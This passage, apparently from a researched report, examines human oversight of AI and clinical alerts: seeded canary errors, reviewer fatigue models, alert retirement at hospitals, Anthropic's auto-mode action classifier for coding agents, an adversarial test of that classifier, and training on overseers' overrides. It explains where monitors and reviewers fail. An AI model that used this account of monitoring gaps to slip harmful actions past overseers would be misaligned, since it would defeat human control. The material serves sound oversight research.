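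In the first stage, always accepting the AI's answer would have scored 90%. The physicians scored 81%, so they must have overridden between 10% and 21% of its correct answers. In the last stage, the AI's reliability was 0%. If that means all its answers were wrong, every correct response was an override, and the physicians caught about 58% of the errors. That is far more than Anthropic's testers caught, but if the physicians had only two categories to choose from, random guessing would have scored about 50%.

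The override rate must therefore have risen from at most 29% in the first stage to at least 58% in the last. A hospital monitoring its log would have seen that something was wrong, even though most of the physicians making the overrides did not. Neely reports that the researchers also recommend that organisations monitor patterns across many decisions. Real failures are usually less abrupt, and a smaller rise would be harder to notice.

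The experiment also tested a popular remedy, in which people form their own view before they see the AI's answer. It did not improve performance. In the last stage, physicians who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The groups were small, and 38% of the physicians were still in training, so the method may not be harmful. It may have failed because people who can't classify a heart sound with confidence have no firm opinion to defend when the AI disagrees.

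The method may also be worth using because it records what the person thought beforehand, which is partly why *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends it. If the log holds both the doctor's first and final answers, an analyst can distinguish doctors who agreed with the AI from those who gave in to it.

### Response time

Seeded tests take work to prepare, but recording response times in software takes almost none. A 40-word command takes about ten seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so someone who approves it in one second has not read all of it. They may still have recognised it, because a developer who has approved the same test command thirty times that morning doesn't need to read it again.

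Long response times show much less about attention, because the developer may have been studying the command or making coffee. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked.

In the experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. They must have used some of the extra minutes to repair the defect after finding it, so time is a weaker sign of attention than the gap suggests. Participants who caught a defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish catches from misses, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

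Other studies show that time and accuracy can change separately. Chen and Howe's volunteers took longer to decide that no target was present when there were many extra targets (22.8 seconds against 13.5), but they did not clearly become better at telling targets from noise. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people found errors faster and felt more confident with a new display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A manager might have mistaken the shorter times for inattention or the higher confidence for better accuracy.

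Changes within one person's record are more useful than comparisons between people. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't increase when the agent's actions become more complicated. Either pattern would be a reason to run a seeded test, but wouldn't justify a reprimand. If overseers learn that managers are tracking review times, they can wait before they click.

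### What seeded tests cost

A seeded error must be harmless if the overseer misses it. Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. Evans and colleagues gave their mammograms fictitious names and kept the results out of official records. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on one, the researchers revealed that it was a test.

Attention is harder to test safely with the dosing adviser. If the hospital seeds a wrong dose for a real patient and the doctor accepts it, somebody has to cancel the order before a nurse gives the drug, and that step can fail too. A fictitious patient would be safer, and could work for a pharmacist who checks orders from another building, but not for a doctor at the bedside. Similarly, airports can only use complete images of fictitious bags where the screener can't see the real bag.

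Tests can also damage trust in the system. A doctor who doesn't know that an error was seeded will blame the adviser for it and may start to reject sound doses. Telling the doctor straight after each test prevents this and provides useful feedback, but it also reminds the doctor to expect more tests.

People behave differently when they expect tests. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but to the extent that suspicion explains it, the later score reflects how people work when they are looking for traps. The extra vigilance benefits an organisation that mainly wants its overseers to be careful, but it distorts any measurement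 of how careful they normally are. A reasonable compromise is to announce that tests take place but not when, and to keep them infrequent.

Mitchell and colleagues, who call seeded errors "canaries", warn that employers may reuse the results to judge performance, which is also a risk with detailed override logs. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Doctors whose bonus depended on catching seeded errors could raise their scores by overriding the AI more often, so the hospital would also need to track the false-override rate.

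Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed canary could trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. A break disrupts little, so the hospital can offer one after a single miss. It should wait for a pattern over many tests before retraining a doctor or drawing conclusions about them, because even a doctor who catches 80% of errors has about a two-in-three chance of missing at least one of five tests.

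Finally, the log needs to mark every seeded entry. Otherwise the planted errors will count against the adviser, the responses to them will distort the override rate, and a later model may learn from recommendations the adviser never made.

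## Reducing interruptions without losing the ones that matter

Overseers who miss seeded errors may be getting too many requests. To decide which requests to cut, an organisation needs to know why people stop responding. Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations, overload and desensitisation, on three and a half years of records from 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners. The records included about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

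For each clinician, the researchers compared the acceptance rate with the number of patients and visits, the number of alerts per visit, and the share of alerts that were repeats. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The researchers used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because there were more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand.

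For the median clinician, about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats. Clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of their reminders that were repeats. Those with more patients or visits accepted reminders about as often as their colleagues, so the alerts seem to matter more than workload. Only one of the six new reminders used to look for desensitisation started with a high acceptance rate that then dropped. It was a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, more of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season.

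These results favour overload, but the finding about repeats has other possible explanations. Clinicians who overrode a drug warning the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats. They may have stopped noticing the warning, or they may have had no reason to change their original decision. There is also evidence of desensitisation from a study cited by Ancker and colleagues, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 junior doctors in Australia described both overload and desensitisation. Some found it tiring to work out what alerts meant, while others recognised an alert by its title and cancelled it. Some had become more careful after making a mistake, but the habit tended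 to return.

In *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues found that doctors at two Boston hospitals overrode 83.3% of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Growing fatigue could explain the rise, but so could a change in the mix of alerts. Doctors overrode 77.4% of first-time alerts and 89.7% of repeats, so a growing share of repeats would raise the overall rate even if doctors treated each kind as before. Many of the overrides were probably justified, since about half of the recorded reasons were that the patient had already tolerated the drug.

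About 440,000 of the 611,000 Boston alerts were repeats, so hiding every repeat would have prevented most of the interruptions. But it would also have removed more than half of the alerts that led a doctor to cancel an order, because doctors heeded about 45,000 repeats and 39,000 first-time alerts. A safer rule would hide a repeat only from the doctor who overrode the original, and show it again if the patient's condition changes.

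### How more review can let more danger through

Even a useful request has a cost if it leaves the overseer less attentive to the next one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this cost for a coding agent. Software gives each action the agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The share of dangerous actions that the reviewer catches depends on *n*, the number of requests reviewed so far:

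catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. If *C* is 25, the catch rate is 80% at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, of which 83 counted as dangerous. A dangerous action can get through because the software lets it run or because a tired reviewer approves it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of mistake and increases the second.

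| Capacity (*C*) | Best share of actions to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the software sends every request to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the reviewer sees 125 requests, and the catch rate is at its minimum of one danger in five for roughly the last 60. At the best setting, the reviewer sees 80 requests, and the catch rate is at its minimum for only about the last 16. The software lets some dangerous actions run at this setting, but the reviewer catches enough of the others to make up for it.

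The formula gives the average number of dangerous requests a reviewer will miss because of one extra request. Suppose the reviewer is past capacity and ten dangerous requests are still to come before the catch rate reaches 20%. One extra request lowers the chance of catching each of them by two percentage points, so the reviewer catches 0.2 fewer on average. The extra request is worth sending only if there is more than a 20% chance that it is dangerous and the reviewer will stop it. When dangerous requests are rare, an extra request does less harm because fewer of the requests that follow it are dangerous.

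Turan assumed the fatigue curve in this simulation instead of measuring it in real people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. The simulated reviewer also takes no breaks and starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous, and the total counts an action that merely needed approval the same as a catastrophic one. The model gives good reason to doubt that more review is always safer, but a company can't use it to decide how many requests to send.

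### Retiring and redesigning alerts

Hospitals can use their override logs to decide which alerts to cut. They usually start by ranking alerts by how often they appear and how often doctors override them. Experts then review a sample of cases for the top-ranked alerts. The hospital can remove an alert that helps nobody. If an alert helps some patients, the hospital can limit it to those patients, make it less intrusive or, if it is vital, make it harder to dismiss.

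The expert review matters because two alerts with the same override rate can deserve opposite treatment. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in which clinicians overrode about 80%. Independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate. In one study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, fewer than a third of overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate. Switching off a kidney alert like that one because doctors ignore it would remove warnings that they were usually wrong to override.

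Vanderbilt University Medical Center turned this work into a competition called Clickbusters. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes two rounds held in 2020. The hospital had 419 alerts of the kind under review. They appeared 488,425 times a week, and staff accepted them 1.5% of the time.

The organisers gave each group of related alerts a burden score: the number of times it appeared plus ten times the number of overridden pop-ups. Flu-vaccine alerts, for instance, appeared 39,740 times, including 6,681 overridden pop-ups, for a score of 106,550. Participants chose alerts from the list, read the comments people had left when overriding them, and checked the medical evidence. The organisers also advised them to email the colleagues who saw an alert most often. Participants could propose changes, but the programme's sponsors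 or clinical committees decided on them (VUMC, 2022).

Participants reviewed 84 alerts. The hospital switched off 10, changed 42 and left 32 as they were. One participant narrowed an alert about bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children. Another replaced a pop-up about children's high blood pressure with a mark beside the reading in the chart.

After the two rounds, about 71,000 fewer alerts appeared each week. McCoy and colleagues had adjusted this figure for changes in alerts that nobody had modified, which was important because the pandemic had altered hospital work. The reduction was 14.6% of the original weekly total. Their reported figure of 15.43% adds together percentages from two rounds with different starting totals.

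A single unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of the 71,000 alerts removed. Without it, the reduction would have been about 6%. Most of the hospital's alerts didn't interrupt anyone, since pop-ups made up only 9% of the original total. McCoy and colleagues don't report how many of the removed alerts were pop-ups, or whether patients did better or worse afterwards. The results clearly show that Clickbusters reduced clutter, but they are weaker evidence that doctors became more attentive.

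The scoring also gave participants a reason to make changes. They could earn 4 points for analysing an alert, up to 11 more for designing, building and evaluating an improvement, and a separate prize for removing the most clicks. The committees' approval and the 32 unchanged alerts suggest that this didn't lead to excessive changes, but a hospital copying the programme could give full points for a well-supported decision to leave an alert unchanged.

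Software can help find alerts to change. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes a system that searched Vanderbilt's log for patterns and suggested new criteria for showing alerts. The suggestions that experts endorsed could have eliminated 9.3% of alerts. Sometimes, though, the main obstacle is getting an organisation to make changes. Hospital staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that their organisation thought carefully before adding a pop-up but rarely changed or retired an old one. They said the organisation considered an alert successful if it worked as designed, whether or not anyone found it helpful.

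In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off all drug-interaction warnings that its commercial database rated "intermediate" and kept those rated "severe". *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that triggered a warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of warnings accepted rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

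The hospital had hoped that doctors would also pay more attention to other kinds of warning. The table shows the results for orders that triggered only one warning, where the researchers could tell which warning the doctor was responding to.

| Type of warning | Accepted before the change | Accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
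| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

After some alerts were removed, doctors accepted the same share of duplicate-drug warnings as before and a smaller share of allergy warnings. This is evidence against the idea that removing some alerts makes people pay more attention to the rest, although doctors may still have been receiving too many alerts for the removal to make a difference.

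Even the improvement for interaction warnings may not reflect any change in behaviour. Suppose doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe warnings and about 1.5% of intermediate ones. The combined rate would be the original 2.1%, and switching off the intermediate warnings would raise it to 3.9% without anyone reading more carefully. The researchers recognise this possibility but couldn't separate the two levels in the earlier data.

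### Why a lower override rate is a bad target

At Bayview, the override rate for interaction warnings in the table fell from 97.9% to 96.1%, but the number of warnings that doctors heeded also fell, from 398 to 175. Nobody reviewed the cases or measured harm to patients, so it is unclear whether the lost warnings mattered. Either way, a manager whose target was a lower override rate would have counted the change as a success.

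Hiding an alert that doctors override more often than average lowers the overall override rate, even if the few warnings they heed prevent serious injuries. A target of lowering this rate also discourages some useful changes, such as removing Riyadh's duplicate-drug warnings, which would have raised it.

Another way to meet the target is to make overriding harder. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same drug-interaction checking service. One displayed warnings differently depending on their severity, while the other displayed them all alike. Doctors complied with 29% of warnings at the first hospital and 10% at the second.

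Doctors complied with the most severe warnings 100% of the time at the first hospital and 34% at the second. But the first hospital had made these warnings *hard stops*, which don't let the doctor continue with the order, so the 100% shows that the software worked, not whether doctors agreed with it. Compliance with moderately severe warnings, 29% at the first hospital and 10% at the second, is better evidence that sorting helps. But the comparison was between two hospitals, not before and after a change, so other differences between them could have contributed.

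Hard stops can also harm patients. In a randomised trial at two Philadelphia medical centres, some clinicians got a nearly hard stop when they ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. They did not reorder the drug in 57% of cases, compared with 14% for clinicians who got the usual warning. But the stop delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately, and the override log would have counted those delays as acceptances. The researchers ended the trial early because of the delays.

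*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of hospital technology, recommends that managers watch several measures together, including response times, reasons for overrides and later effects on safety. If doctors still see an alert, the imaginary hospital from earlier sections could track how often the alert interrupts them and how many needed warnings they wrongly dismiss.

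Once a hospital removes an alert, its override log no longer shows whether anyone needed it. The hospital can keep the rule running without displaying the alert and check what happens to the patients who would have triggered it. This takes a long time when harm is rare. If none of 300 such patients comes to harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 1%. That risk is too high to justify removing an alert about a potentially fatal reaction, but it may be acceptable for an alert about mild nausea.

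### Replacing most requests with an automated check

Makers of AI agents can go further and let software answer most approval requests. In Anthropic's "auto mode" for Claude Code, a classifier checks each action the agent proposes. It is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's systems. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

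Many users were already avoiding the requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, the classifier would add a check where there had been almost none.

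Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, from overwriting a scratch file (0) through deleting rows from a live database (7) to leaking a company's entire source code (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could exclude harm the user had requested.

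Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained unrequested harm with a severity of 7 or more. In auto mode, 2.4% did, and the rate was also lower at every other severity level Anthropic tested. This evidence is useful because it comes from real projects, unlike the earlier test with 1,053 paid testers.

But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic hasn't published how often it flagged each kind. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, for example, flagged cases of serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. If it flagged manual sessions more often than auto-mode sessions, auto mode's advantage would be larger than it appears.

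The users weren't assigned to the two methods at random either. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the people using it had chosen it, and they may have been more experienced or done different kinds of work. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions there were or whether people checked the AI's grades. The classifier probably does stop more dangerous actions than a typical user clicking through requests, since it also did far better in the controlled test, but the production figures don't establish that it cuts serious harm by more than half.

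Automated checks need upkeep, as hospital alerts do. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

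Mitchell and colleagues would rather redesign the requests so that people can judge them well. They argue that developers should take overseers' needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. They describe expert attention as a scarce resource and don't want a person to approve every command. They would let agents act freely within set limits and use software checks only for what needs no judgement. A person would then review the completed work as a whole, with all its changes shown together.

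The disagreement is mainly about who should make the difficult decisions. Software can check whether a file is in the right format, but deciding whether the user wanted it deleted takes judgement, and Anthropic's classifier makes that decision too. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who rarely make such decisions lose the skill and the knowledge of the project that they need to make them. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. In auto mode, a user who has paid little attention to the session may have to start approving actions again just after the classifier has blocked several in a row.

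Turan's model leaves this problem out. Its reviewer gets worse only by reviewing too much, so fewer requests always leave the reviewer fresher. If people also get worse from lack of practice, a system could send them too few requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do some of the work without AI, but acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Several of their proposals are untested with AI agents.

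The two approaches can work together. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands, which is some evidence that people engage more with larger pieces of work. Companies such as Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, already let agents work overnight in auto mode and have engineers review the finished code in the morning. That review can catch a bad design, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database. Automated checks are most valuable for actions that can't be undone.

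Automation also changes the override log. If the classifier handles routine commands, the user sees mostly blocked or doubtful ones, and will probably reject more than 3% of them even if the user is no more careful than before. To compare the log before and after automation, the company would have to record every action the classifier allowed or blocked, along with the user's decisions, and have experts review a sample of each.

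## Training a model on what overseers chose

Reviewing alerts one by one, as Vanderbilt's clinicians did, is slow. Developers can train a model on millions of log entries if they skip the review and label accepted outputs good and overridden ones bad. Some hospitals have used such labels to train filters that predict which alerts doctors will override, then hide those alerts. Singh and colleagues want to train the system to recommend what the overseer did instead of following its output. Both methods train the model on careless responses as well as considered ones.

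### Filters that hide likely overrides

To build a filter, a hospital lists the data its software had before each old alert appeared, such as the patient's diagnoses, the department and the doctor's past responses. It then trains a model to estimate from these data how likely a doctor is to accept a new alert. The filter hides alerts that score below a chosen threshold.

In 2022 Siru Liu and colleagues tested a filter on a year of medication alerts from an American university medical centre. They set its threshold to keep at least 99% of the alerts doctors had accepted. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, a later paper with the same lead author, repeats the main results. The filter would have hidden 294,871 alerts in the test data, or 54.1%. Doctors had accepted 430 of these, or 0.9% of all accepted alerts. The share of alerts accepted would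 have risen from about 9% to 19%, even if doctors read them no more carefully.

That filter ran only on old data. In *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020) describe one that New York University's hospital system used on real appointments. It filtered reminders to offer the shingles vaccine. Clinicians' response rates ranged from 0 to 92%, so the researchers relied heavily on each clinician's own history. They retrained the model every day and aimed to hide the half of the reminders least likely to get a response.

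For six weeks, Chen and colleagues turned the filter on and off in alternate weeks. It hid 43.7% of the reminders. Clinicians ordered an average of 326 vaccines a week with the filter on and 331 with it off. With only three weeks of each, though, the true loss could have been around 40 orders a week, or about one in eight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how clinicians would have responded to the hidden reminders.

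*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten hospital studies and found reductions in alerts of 14% to 90%. This range is weak evidence about override filters. The 90% came from a Korean system trained on prescribing errors, which cut monthly alerts from 1,613 to 158. Only two of the ten studies predicted how doctors would respond, and neither hospital was using the result. None of the studies tested its model at another hospital. A July 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, still cites only single-site evidence for filters that learn individual prescribers' habits.

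### What a low miss rate leaves out

The 0.9% in Liu's study reflects the alerts doctors accepted, which may differ from the alerts patients needed. In a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 alerts, patients need 500. The clinicians are tired, so they heed only 20% of those 500 and 2% of the rest.

| | Needed | Unneeded | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "accepted" | 100 | 190 | 290 |
| Labelled "overridden" | 400 | 9,310 | 9,710 |
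| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The label is wrong for 400 of the 500 needed alerts, and about two-thirds of the alerts labelled "accepted" are unneeded. A filter trained on this log learns to reproduce the choices clinicians made out of fatigue as well as those that reflect their judgement.

The damage depends on whether clinicians are equally tired of every kind of alert. If they are, the filter can still work, because they remain ten times as likely to accept a needed alert as an unneeded one. The hospital could hide every alert with less than a 10% chance of acceptance and still show the needed ones, if the model has enough information to distinguish needed alerts from unneeded ones.

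But suppose half of the 10,000 alerts concern kidney function, and clinicians dismiss all of those by habit, including 300 that patients need. The filter will learn to hide all 5,000, so clinicians will no longer see 60% of the alerts that patients need. The measured results will still look excellent, because the filter halves the number of alerts, hides none that clinicians accepted and doubles the acceptance rate from 2.9% to 5.8%. Such habits are plausible, since reviewers have sometimes judged most overrides of kidney alerts inappropriate.

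Liu's results also don't show how many of the overrides were right. Doctors had overridden about 294,400 of the alerts that the filter would have hidden. If just 1% of those overrides were wrong, the filter would have hidden more than 2,900 needed alerts, nearly seven times the 430 counted in the published miss rate. If almost all of the overrides were right, as reviewers have often found with allergy alerts, the filter would have hidden few needed alerts. To find out, the hospital would have to review a sample of the hidden alerts and judge whether each was needed.

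When doctors override almost every alert, a filter can predict their responses accurately without learning anything from them. At the Birmingham hospital that Masud and colleagues studied, software that hid every allergy alert would have predicted prescribers' responses correctly 98.9% of the time. A more sophisticated model would have had only 1,074 acceptances to learn from. Little in the data would have trained it to keep the most dangerous alerts, because prescribers overrode those almost as often as the others.

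Masud and colleagues propose using facts about the patient instead. They estimate that the hospital could hide 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had already received the drug. The lower figure counts only alerts for patients who received it after the allergy was on record. This rule needs its own safety check, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone read the alerts.

Personalised filters also affect some patients more than others. At New York University, the chance that a doctor would get a vaccine reminder for a patient depended partly on how often that doctor had ignored earlier ones. The least responsive doctors would lose the most reminders, although their patients may be the most likely to miss a vaccine. Chen and colleagues took the low response rate as a sign that clinicians considered most of the reminders inappropriate, but busy clinicians can also ignore reminders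 about vaccines their patients should have.

Experts can catch such mistakes if the software only suggests changes. The Vanderbilt system that searched for patterns in the log made 1,727 suggestions, and the researchers judged 96 helpful, either because the hospital had already made a similar change or because clinicians agreed with the suggestion. The number is low partly because 425 suggestions concerned alerts that the hospital had since retired.

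Other suggestions were unsafe. Staff in a psychiatric consultation department rarely accepted an urgent alert about suicidal patients, so one suggestion was to stop showing it to them. Clinicians rejected this because a provider's department has no bearing on whether the patient is in danger, and said the staff might need retraining. An automatic filter trained on the same log could have hidden the alert without anyone noticing.

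### Learning from pharmacists

Labels should be better when the overseer's job is to look for mistakes. Hospital pharmacists, for example, check doctors' prescriptions and intervene when something seems wrong, which amounts to overriding a doctor instead of a machine.

Johns, Guendouz and colleagues (2025), in *Using machine learning to predict pharmaceutical interventions*, trained two models on about 2.06 million prescription entries from the University Hospital of Strasbourg. Pharmacists had intervened on 12.7% of them. One model found 46% of the interventions in the test data and the other found 53%. The models were given the drug, how the patient took it, the patient's age and sex, the department and some laboratory results. They were not given the dose, the diagnosis or the patient's other drugs, so they could hardly reproduce a pharmacist's objection based on any of these. Even careful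 overrides are of limited use for training if the model's inputs leave out the information the overseer used.

Pharmacists' logs also contain errors that nobody caught. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, trained a model on 75,200 prescriptions for blood thinners at a Korean hospital, where pharmacists had intervened on 1.1% in 2020. For the test, at least two pharmacists independently reviewed every such prescription on two days in 2024 and found that 12 of 466 (2.6%) needed intervention. Prescribing may have changed in four years, and there were only 12 cases, but the higher figure suggests routine checks may miss a good share of errors. Each missed error enters the training data as a correct prescription.

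Jeong and colleagues combined the model with fixed rules and repeated the review at two other hospitals. The system flagged all 120 errors the reviewers found, but it raised 522 alerts for 1,880 prescriptions. The rules may account for much of this result, so it doesn't show that the model overcame the gaps in its training data. The researchers could still look for missed errors because their reviewers also read the prescriptions the system hadn't flagged.

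### An override as a preference

A filter can hide bad advice but can't improve it. To get better doses from the imaginary hospital's dosing adviser, developers would have to train it on the doses doctors prescribed in place of its own. When a doctor changes 5 mg of warfarin to 3 mg, Singh and colleagues treat the change as a preference for 3 mg over 5 mg for that patient.

Developers commonly learn from preferences with the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each option a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict which option a person will choose:

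probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the AI's error rate. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. During training, the software looks for the scores that make people's choices most probable. If 70% of doctors choose A, A ends up 0.85 points ahead. The system can then recommend the option with the highest score.

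Singh and colleagues argue that overrides are better training data than the comparisons used to train chatbots. The person choosing is an expert treating a real patient, and the clinic can later see how the patient fared. A modified recommendation also contains more information than a choice between two answers. Changing 5 mg to 3 mg, for example, shows that the original dose was roughly right but should be lower. The records also accumulate quickly. They roughly estimate that 50 clinicians who manage chronic illness could produce 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months.

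Singh and colleagues report no empirical validation, and their examples are hypothetical, so for now their proposal can be judged only on its reasoning. They also work for Altitude, a company building such a system, and argue that whoever starts collecting overrides early will gain a growing advantage over competitors.

Their main change to the Bradley-Terry model is to give more weight to clinicians who are good at the task in question. The weight depends on the clinician's capability score, which runs from 0 to 1. They write it as κ (kappa), but it has nothing to do with the kappa that measures agreement between reviewers. The formula becomes:

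probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(β × (score of A − score of B)))

β = β0 + β1 × κ

The baseline β0 gives every clinician's choices some weight, and β1 sets how much that weight increases with capability. Suppose β0 is 0.1, β1 is 1 and the better treatment is two points ahead. The formula predicts that a clinician with a capability of 0.9 will choose it 88% of the time, and one with a capability of 0.2 only 65% of the time. The first clinician's choices are therefore stronger evidence of which treatment is better, and they change the scores more.

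### Suppression bias

Singh and colleagues illustrate the need for these weights with SGLT2 inhibitors, which reduce the risk of a hospital stay for heart failure by about 26%. A system correctly recommends that 50 primary care clinicians each start a patient on one of these drugs, but 35 refer the patient to a cardiologist instead because they aren't sure they can manage the treatment.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model, fitted to 35 choices for referral and 15 for the drug, scores referral 0.85 points higher and leads the system to stop recommending the drug. This is *suppression bias*, in which a trained model stops making correct recommendations because many overseers rejected them for reasons other than quality. It is most likely with effective treatments that are difficult to start, where good advice could also help most.

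Singh and colleagues would rather help the 35 clinicians. The system could show the same recommendation along with a starting dose, a date for the next blood test, and confirmation that the patient's kidney function and potassium have been checked. Until that help exists, a referral may be the safer choice for a patient whose clinician can't manage the drug. The model should learn that this clinician needs support, not that the drug is a poor treatment.

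A simplified weighted vote shows how well the capability weights work. Suppose the 15 clinicians who start the drug have a capability of 0.9 and the 35 who refer have 0.2. With β1 set to 1, each vote counts for β0 + κ, where κ is the clinician's capability.

| Weighting | Votes for the drug | Votes for referral | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 15 | 35 | Drug suppressed |
| β0 = 0.1 | 15 × 1.0 = 15 | 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 | Drug recommended |
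| β0 = 0.5 | 15 × 1.4 = 21 | 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 | Drug suppressed |

The outcome changes when β0 reaches about 0.33. The paper gives no values for β0 or β1, so its claim that the framework is "robust to suppression bias by construction" is too strong. The outcome depends just as much on the capability estimates. If the 35 clinicians had a capability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the drug would lose, 15 to 17.5, even with β0 at 0.1.

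The remedy may be somewhat more robust than this vote suggests. One can read the paper's training formula as applying the weight twice, once inside the probability and once as a multiplier. On that reading, the weights are squared, and the drug would win 29.4 to 17.2 with β0 at 0.5. It would lose only if β0 were above about 1.1.

A deeper problem is that the formula treats less capable clinicians as more random. It predicts that even a clinician with a capability of 0 will choose the drug more than half the time if the drug is the better option. But in another of the paper's examples, 80% of early-career nurse practitioners override the recommendation. The formula can't produce that figure while also scoring the drug above referral. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many decisions, whereas a lack of confidence pushes all of these clinicians towards referral. Lower weights reduce this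 bias but don't remove it. Singh and colleagues also plan to sort overrides into their five types and give less weight to those caused by a lack of skill, which would help if the software could recognise them reliably.

### Who counts as capable

Because the software can't measure capability directly, it estimates each clinician's capability from how well the model's current scores predict that clinician's choices. It then uses these estimates to update the scores, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. Clinicians who agree with the model therefore get higher capability estimates, and the model learns mostly from them.

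In the heart-failure example, this could make the original mistake permanent. If everyone counts equally at first, referral wins by 35 to 15. The 35 clinicians who refer then agree with the model, so they look capable and the 15 who start the drug look incapable. If their capabilities become 0.9 and 0.2, with β0 at 0.1, referral wins the next round by 35 to 4.5. If the software had started by assuming that the 15 were the capable ones, it would have settled on the drug from the same log.

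A real system would be less fragile because it would estimate capability from many decisions. A nurse who avoids one drug but handles other heart-failure treatments well could still get a high score. Singh and colleagues also propose basing initial estimates on credentials, training and experience. But they concede that the process could settle on any internally consistent answer, including one that reflects clinicians' shared bias rather than what is good for patients.

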